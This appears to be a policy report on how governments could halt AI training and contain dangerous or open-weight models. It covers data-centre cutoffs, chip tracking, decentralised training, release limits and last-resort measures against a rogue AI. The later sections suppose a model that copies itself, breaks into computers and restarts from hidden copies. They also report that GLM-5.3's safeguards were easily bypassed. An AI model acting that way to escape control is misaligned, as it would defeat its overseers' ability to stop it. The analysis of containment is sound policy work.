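Data-centre owners could act within hours. They can cut off a customer as quickly as Amazon cut off users of Fable, and they can switch off the chips. To stop training but allow inference, they would also have to know what each customer's chips were doing. If nobody could establish that reliably, governments might have to power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival countries check that they had done so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a last resort because it would also end inference. An order to the power company alone might not be enough, since many data centres have their own generators.

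A power cut interrupts a training run without erasing it. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training and could continue from the latest copy once the power came back, so the cut would have to last as long as the danger did.

The table gives a rough idea of how soon training would suffer if everyone obeyed.

| Stage | Main companies | What an order would stop | Effect on training |
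|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Expansion of chip factories | After years |
| Chip factories | TSMC | New AI chips and many other chips | Over months and years |
| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; TSMC | New AI chips, with less harm to other electronics | Over months and years |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Orders and sales of AI chips | Over months and years |
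| Cloud companies and data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Training on their chips | Within hours |
| Power | Utilities and owners of generators | Everything at the site | At once |

Many of the measures for stopping AI training need no new technology. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, or closing chip factories in a way other countries could verify. They gave their lowest rating to mechanisms built into chips that would report a chip's location or restrict what it does. A year later, Barnett wrote that monitoring mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand tampering by a state.

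### Plans for stopping training

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place would have to move them to a monitored site.

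These limits are strict enough to forbid training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could continue to use existing models, because the agreement would restrict new training but not inference.

That exemption makes sense only if no existing model is too dangerous to run, and the American government doubted that when it ordered the withdrawal of Fable. If an existing model is too dangerous, governments would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

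The agreement would also restrict research, since better methods let developers do more with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for officials to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett points out that these measures would work less well if AI systems did the research. Against countries that broke the rules or stayed outside, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate. Barnett says it might have to use military force in extreme cases.

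*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some of the rules into the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine chips designed not to exceed a set amount of computation with limits on production and a global register of chips. Officials would then not have to persuade every operator on the day of the halt. But the plan depends on built-in mechanisms that are not ready, and it would not affect older chips unless somebody could modify them.

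The moratorium on chip production that Barnett and colleagues described is simpler to check, because other countries can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a factory is running. Barnett and colleagues thought the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough, but the world's stock of AI chips has grown considerably since they wrote in 2025.

Some campaigners go further and want governments to dismantle the supply chain and get rid of existing AI chips, with compensation for the owners. They argue that an agreement permitting some uses of AI chips needs constant checking, and that a government can start training as soon as it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the second point and estimate that a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others time to respond. They still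 prefer to keep the chips, because dismantling them would also take away the AI services people already use.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

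### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 H100s would let small companies and universities keep some chips without supervision.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²³ in a year. One unmonitored site would pass 10²² operations, the level at which a developer needs approval, in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach the absolute ceiling of 10²⁴. So the limit on chips makes the ceiling hard to break at a single site, but the authorities would have to rely on developers to come forward to enforce the lower threshold.

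About 500 such sites would need a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling, even if they lost no time exchanging results. Their 8,000 chips would cost around $250 million at 2025 prices. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training. In ideal conditions, that half could complete the same run in three or four days. A government that monitored only the largest data centres would therefore remove by far the quickest way to do a run of this size.

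But the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how many sites a developer would need to match today's 10²⁶ run if the requirement falls threefold or tenfold a year.

| Improvement in efficiency | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
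| Threefold a year | 500 | 165 | 55 | 18 |
| Tenfold a year | 500 | 50 | 5 | Half of one |

Barnett cites estimates that the necessary computation falls by as much as sixtyfold a year. After two years at that rate, one site could do the work in about seven weeks. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers test new methods by training models, and the agreement would also restrict the research. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold.

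Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could lower the limits whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. But each reduction would bring more people under supervision. If the limit on unmonitored chips fell threefold a year, it would go from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and a single H100 would exceed it after three. Soon afterwards it would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research.

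Barnett judges some of these losses easier for a government to reverse than others. Countries that refuse inspections may later accept them, and officials can find some hidden chips with enough effort. Barnett rates progress in training methods as almost impossible to undo.

### Chips that nobody has counted

Any limit on chips requires a count of the chips that already exist. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

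Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. One used reports of chips diverted from legitimate buyers, adjusted for false allegations and unreported cases. The other used evidence about the sellers of smuggled chips in China and the quantities they traded. The two results overlap substantially, which makes them more credible, although the highest figure is more than five times the lowest.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

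The median estimate is over 80 times the 8,000 chips in the calculation above, so Scher and colleagues worry more about the number of untracked chips than about their share of the world's total. As the total grows, a government could track a larger share and still miss enough chips for a dangerous training run.

However, the Chinese government may be able to find chips that American officials cannot. Many are presumably in data centres that pay for electricity and have local officials nearby. If China joined a halt, it could probably find most of the large groups of smuggled chips within its borders, much as it found most of the large bitcoin mines in 2021. Chinese cooperation would therefore help more with counting chips than tighter American export controls would.

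*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few factories make the chips, whereas a developer might combine many modest data centres that attract little attention. Inspectors could start without new technology by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. For the next generation of chips, Barnett wants governments to require a location device that nobody can turn off. Barnett also suggests putting limits on direct sales to small buyers and offering them access through cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a few large sites.

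Governments could also undermine the count. A government that expects a worldwide ban has reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and it may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Even a government that complied would have trouble proving it if it had secret sites.

### Chips for rent

Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, without having to import them. A new American rule aims to restrict this. From 19 November 2026 it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is too early to tell how well the rule works.

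Rented chips are less of a problem for an emergency halt than smuggled ones, because the customer can't hide them and the owner can end the work at any moment. But the government has to get the owner to cooperate, which may be harder if the owner is in a third country, and the owner has to know who the customer is. The United States might persuade a foreign data-centre company to cooperate by threatening to withhold future chips, though perhaps not in time to stop a training run that was nearly finished.

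### Training across many sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of spreading a training run over several places. In one, distributed training, a single organisation links data centres that it owns or rents. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, both among the leading models of their time. Distributed training makes inspection harder, because no single site contains the whole run, but an order to the organisation still stops the whole run.

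Decentralised training is a more serious problem for a halt. Many contributors provide chips over the internet, and no central organisation controls the run. By mid-2025 two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models were less than a sixth of the size of the largest LLaMA model from 2023 and performed worse than others of similar size, although the developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

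Newer methods made these runs possible by reducing the communication between groups of chips, often by a factor of 500. Barnett notes that large AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing improvements in 2026, so someone has quite possibly trained a larger model this way since.

In a fully decentralised training run, the network would carry on if an authority shut down one contributor, and new contributors could join without anyone's permission. No project had achieved this by mid-2025, but several were trying. Volunteers have pooled large amounts of computing power before, in Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's own computers and had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. AI training is a different kind of work, so this does not show that volunteers could train a leading model.

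Reducing the communication in a decentralised training run does not reduce the computation, so contributors would still have to find thousands of AI chips, or far more consumer ones. Companies with large data centres can also use the same methods. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay ahead, and controls on chips to remain useful, for the foreseeable future.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth in and out of data centres that inspectors can reach. Answering users' questions (inference) requires much less of this traffic than training with chips elsewhere, so a limit could leave enough capacity for inference but too little for efficient joint training. They thought this would need only small changes to existing technology, but newer training methods that send less data between sites would require a stricter limit.

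### Too much power, or too little reach

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, supports giving governments the ability to restrain AI. But he worries that an international halt would concentrate power, because someone has to decide who may train AI and for what purpose. He also worries that democracies might give up a lead over authoritarian states.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers in their plan, which include monitoring chips and tracking researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it would see the new government powers as a certain harm, accepted to prevent a speculative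 danger.

The more immediate practical problem is that other countries may refuse to halt training. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country has around 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI says 1 million is enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. So even if the United States and its allies stopped every chip shipment, China could keep training powerful models.

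Control of the supply chain would make it hard for China to expand its AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Such control could keep China from catching up with future American data centres, but it would not stop training on the chips China already has.

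The Chinese government might also want a halt. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing too is slightly safer. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a sensible government would also hold back. Both countries would then obey largely out of self-interest, as the airlines did in September 2001, and inspections would mainly reassure each country that the other was complying.

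The example only works if both governments believe roughly the same numbers. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will see a rival's halt as an opportunity. Smaller countries could undermine an agreement in the same way, and Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, some third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Carlsmith also doubts that governments could keep up a strict halt for decades, since leaders change and research is hard to police. He would use a shorter halt to make AI safer, including with the help of AI systems. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, because the systems doing the safety research might be unsafe themselves. They all agree that limits on compute can gain time, but disagree about how much time the world needs and how to use it.

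### Training and bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for halting an activity that depends on specialised chips and electricity. For now, AI training is easier than mining to confine to large sites, because AI chips, unlike mining machines, have to exchange results.

Partial enforcement also affects bitcoin mining and AI training differently. A miner who loses half their machines still earns about half as many bitcoins, but a developer who loses half their chips takes roughly twice as long to finish the model. Over a few months, a halt that reached most large data centres could prevent the largest training runs altogether, even if many smaller ones continued. Over several years, the delay would matter less.

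Timing matters more for AI because a training run eventually ends. Inspectors who discover an illegal bitcoin mine after a year can still prevent its future mining, but if they discover a training run after it has finished, the developer already has the weights. Training also leaves no public record like bitcoin's, so a government might not learn of a violation until somebody released the model or an employee reported it.

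A large electricity supply makes an operation visible to local officials, but they still have to act. China's illegal mines probably use about as much power as all of OpenAI's computing did at the end of 2025, and local officials who tolerate them might also protect an illegal AI data centre.

Owners of AI chips have one reason to cooperate that miners lacked. A cloud company that obeyed a halt on training could still earn money from inference on the same chips. But its data centres would keep running at full power, so inspectors could no longer check compliance from the electricity meter alone. They would have to tell training from inference on working chips, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most verification methods needed years of development.

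## Stopping AI models whose weights are public

To stop a model whose weights are public, a government would have to reach everyone who has both a copy and the chips to run it. No single company could switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026.

In late 2026 the leading open-weight models are a few months behind the best hosted ones. The largest don't fit on a home computer, which gives authorities some control over heavy use. But a group with about half a million dollars to spend on chips can run one privately.

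### The leading models and their lag

The highest-scoring open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the model's weights on the sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when a publicly available hosted model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score of 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading hosted model, Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. Developers may have reached all of these scores earlier with models they kept private.

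Ergo's 177 days start on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. No hosted model before Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi must score higher than Fable 5. Less than five months after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, anyone could download a model that did better on this index. Kimi may not be as good at hacking, though, which is what had worried officials.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, performed about as well as hosted models from four to seven months before. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and about six in general ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*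 (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has narrowed or widened since the summer.

A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between tasks. A Korean summary of Moonshot's results, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5%, while a leading commercial model scored 65%.

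Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of China's AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

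Nobody knows how many copies of these models exist. Hosting sites can count downloads, but one company may download the same file many times, and people can pass on copies without going through the site.

### Storing and running one copy

Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte. They would take about two hours and 13 minutes to download over a connection that carries 1 billion bits a second, and they would fit on a portable drive.

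Running the model takes much more expensive equipment, because the chips need quick access to all the weights. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total. The weights would leave 128 GB for everything else, including the text of every conversation in progress. That is enough for a few users but not for a busy service.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). At 16 bits per weight, they take up 5.6 TB. Users can round each weight to 4 bits, which reduces the file to 1.4 TB, usually with a small loss of quality. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model best at hacking, has only 320 billion weights.

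The table counts only the memory for the weights themselves, so most users would need somewhat more.

| Model | Size of weights | Download at 1 gigabit a second | Smallest hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 40 H200 chips |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 3 hours | 10 H200 chips, so two servers |
| Typical leading open model | 1 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes | One server of eight H200 chips |
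| GLM-5.3, 4 bits | 160 GB | 21 minutes | Two H200 chips, or a workstation with 256 GB |
| Model with 40 billion weights, 4 bits | 20 GB | Under 3 minutes | A laptop with 32 GB |

A workstation or laptop would produce text much more slowly than a server. Smaller models are also less capable. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the leader on an index from 1 September. The best model that would run on one server was ten points below the top, and the best for a single chip was 23 below.

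### Serving millions of users

The number of chips a large service would need depends on how fast each one generates text. Generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it ran at a tenth of that speed while generating text, it would produce roughly 480 tokens a second, or 41 million a day.

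Suppose ten million people each want 5,000 tokens a day, or several pages of text. Serving them would take about 1,200 chips running constantly, and perhaps 3,000 to handle the busiest hours. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues used, 3,000 chips would cost more than $90 million. They would draw about 2 megawatts, a fiftieth of the power used by a very large training run.

So a fairly ordinary data centre could serve ten million light users. People who leave AI agents working for hours need far more computing power. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI handled for outside developers' software at the end of March. Much of this is probably text that the models read, which takes less computation per token than text they write.

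An order to Fireworks could therefore stop an enormous amount of use, but customers could move to another host with spare chips and, unlike the customers who lost Fable, keep using the same model.

### The argument over scale

Barnett argues that once the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model are public, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. This category covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could greatly speed up the development of a model that would, and models that somebody could modify to do either.

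The hardware figures support Barnett's concern. Even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. An H200 is no faster than an H100 but has more memory, so 16 of them would stay within the limit and hold Kimi K3.1 Pro with memory left over. At the speed estimated above, they could run about 150 agents at once, each generating 50 tokens a second.

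Governments could limit the memory of unsupervised hardware as well as its speed. Barnett mentions a memory cap as a possible defence against training spread over many small sites. But a cap low enough to prevent unsupervised hardware from running GLM-5.3 would put anyone with two H200s under supervision.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, even if its developer never released it. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save copies along the way, so the weights exist in many places before training ends. Complete logs would not prove that nobody had kept a copy, because someone with access to the chips might be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as power use. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. A government that had deleted every copy therefore could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion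 an unsolved problem.

If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, as Meta first did with LLaMA, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further. But they could not rule out that someone in the group had made another copy.

Kryś and colleagues reply that running a model for many users takes costly hardware in central data centres, where authorities can intervene. Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers gives some support for this, since the obstacle they named most often was the high cost of infrastructure (27%).

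However, Kryś and colleagues add that volunteers might one day run models, as well as train them, over a network that nobody controls. Some start-ups were working on this in 2025. Such a network would probably be slow for the largest models, because each token would have to pass through several computers connected by ordinary internet lines. But the delay might not matter to someone who could leave an agent working overnight.

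### Harms that need many copies, and harms that need one

Whether closing the large services would be enough depends on the harm, because some harms grow with the amount of computing used. Running personalised frauds against millions of people requires generating millions of conversations, so closing the large services would reduce the harm even if some fraudsters kept private copies. The same is true of mass propaganda and of jobs being lost to AI faster than people can adapt.

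Other harms require only one copy of a model. Developers of the Firefox web browser often publish the code that repairs a security flaw before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these repairs and built attacks that succeeded against six recent versions of the browser. A user only had to load a web page for an attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000, or less than two days on one server if a chip rents for $3 an hour.

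Firefox has about 200 million users, so a very small operation could do widespread damage. Taking GLM-5.3 away from 99% of its users would hardly reduce that danger. Browser makers could do more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Help with making a biological weapon would be worse, because one group might need only a few correct answers, and no software update can protect people from the weapon.

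AI research lies somewhere between these cases. Barnett fears that a model able to automate research could find better training methods by running, without a large training cluster. A group with 16 chips could look for such methods, though it could not test many of them by training models. But one important discovery, once published, would help everybody.

A model that could copy itself to new machines without human help would make the distinction less useful. It might begin as one copy and then rent or break into enough computers to operate on a large scale. It could still be stopped at the data centres, but only if their owners noticed in time.

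### The remaining levers

A government that wanted to restrict a published model would have to combine several partial measures.

| Lever | What it could stop | What it would miss | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Easy downloads | Existing copies, file-sharing networks | Lawful users lose the model |
| Cloud companies | Large services and many rented copies | Private hardware, uncooperative countries | Inspection of customers' work |
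| Chip owners | Use at registered sites | Hidden chips, home computers | Supervision of small firms and universities |
| Internet providers | Some downloads and public services | Copies moved on drives, private use | Surveillance, blocking of lawful sites |
| Publishers' governments | Future releases | Weights already public | Diplomatic concessions |
| Limits before release | Every later copy of a withheld model | Leaks, developers in other countries | Less access for research and business |

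Hosting sites and cloud companies could act fastest. Hugging Face can remove a model's page within minutes, and a company that serves models to customers knows which ones it is running. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act.

Stopping a public model is harder for a company that only rents out chips, because it may not know what its customers are running. A list of forbidden files would not be enough, because a customer who rounds the weights or trains the model a little further gets a different file with much the same abilities. The company would have to examine what its customers run, including customers with confidential data. The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve this problem, since it does not apply to small hosts or to someone running a private copy.

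Chip owners with their own machines would need closer supervision. Barnett describes how inspectors could either look for prohibited work, such as weapons development, or check that the chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small groups of chips. Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness rating to the technology for extending the checks to consumer hardware.

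Internet providers could block sites that offer the weights, but blocking all of Hugging Face would also cut people off from every harmless model on the site. Providers could also look for unusually large downloads. A terabyte would stand out on most home connections, but not at a data centre, and encryption hides what the file contains. Anyone can avoid the network by sending a drive by post. Once the model is on a private server, using it creates no more traffic than ordinary messaging.

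### Agreement with China

The Chinese government could order Moonshot or Z.ai not to publish a new model, much as the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic. American officials would have to persuade it to do so, and they have been cautious even about penalties. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House, to avoid raising tensions with China, had held back from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with foreign firms. As of mid-October, the US had not put any Chinese publisher on the list over claims of copying from American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

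In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to tell the public when they used Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage reliance on the models without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure would also show the government which companies to contact in an emergency, as the Reserve Banks' lists identified gold owners in 1933. It would miss private users and anyone who lied.

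Blacklisting a publisher cannot recall the models it has already released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security objects to controls on open models because developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about domestic misuse.

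China has a reason to cooperate on the most dangerous models, because attackers can use a published model against Chinese hospitals and power stations as easily as American ones. However, the Chinese government may consider the danger smaller than American officials do, or value the influence its companies gain by giving models away.

### Limits before release

Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to limiting the release of dangerous models or giving access only to selected users. Two ways of making release safer were much less developed. One is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy is hard to use. The other is to build models that nobody can retrain for dangerous work.

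Z.ai tried a gentler method with GLM-5.3, waiting two weeks before releasing the weights while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That gave defenders some time, but did not make the model safe to publish. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the weakness is not surprising, because a publisher cannot block a dangerous request once the model is running on somebody else's computer.

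Moonshot instead tried to remove dangerous knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking cybersecurity material out of some of its training. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. That is a small drop for a safety measure, probably because hacking is closely related to ordinary programming.

American policy has mostly left published weights unrestricted. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule, which it later abandoned, that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but not open ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026) reported a similar exemption from the government's review of new models. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but wants them to go through the same risk review as hosted ones, because publishing a model's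 weights does not remove its risks.

A review could use the lag between hosted and open-weight models as a warning period. When a hosted model shows a dangerous ability, governments can expect an open-weight model with similar ability within about three to seven months. That may be long enough to repair critical software or ask a few publishers to wait, but it is very short for negotiating a treaty.

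### Last-resort measures

If a dangerous AI were spreading by itself across many countries, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure it ran on. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for the research organisation RAND: shutting down the global internet, using a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one. In principle, one country could attempt any of these quickly and without other countries' consent.

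According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these methods was reliable, and they could cause catastrophic damage. The internet has so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting all of it may be practically impossible, according to the news site 112.ua's account of Vermeer's work. Even a complete shutdown would only stop copies from communicating and spreading, and a model on a private server would keep running. An electromagnetic pulse would harm hospitals and power grids, and some data centres are shielded against it. The rogue AI might also use a specialised AI to its own advantage.

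*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that authorities escalate gradually. They would first isolate particular systems, then close networks or data centres. They would cut off power only to prevent something even worse, because a large-scale outage could endanger billions of people. The AI could also start again from copies hidden on other devices if authorities restored service before finding and removing it.

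This plan depends on detecting the danger early. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI has already gained control of substantial resources. Open models make early detection harder, because people can modify and run them with little oversight. So extreme measures would be least reliable against open models, which are also the hardest to control by ordinary means.

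### The case for open weights

Restricting open models would also take away some benefits. Mozilla, which favours open models, gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, where a hosted model would not work. Open models also let organisations keep confidential records on their own machines, and a wider choice of models makes everybody less dependent on a few large companies.

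Open models also help people defend their computers, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, although they criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards. A small software company can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in its own products without applying to Anthropic for access. But attackers can use it too, and they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

The June withdrawal gave customers another reason to want their own copy of a model. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 (the day after the order according to Lawfare, 16 June according to CAISI) and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. Soon afterwards, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

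Copies that customers run themselves weaken a halt on all AI, but they could help a halt limited to the most capable models. If hospitals, banks and public offices had older open models ready, they could keep essential services going and would have less reason to demand exemptions. Officials could decide in advance which older models were safe enough for this, and have these organisations practise switching to them.
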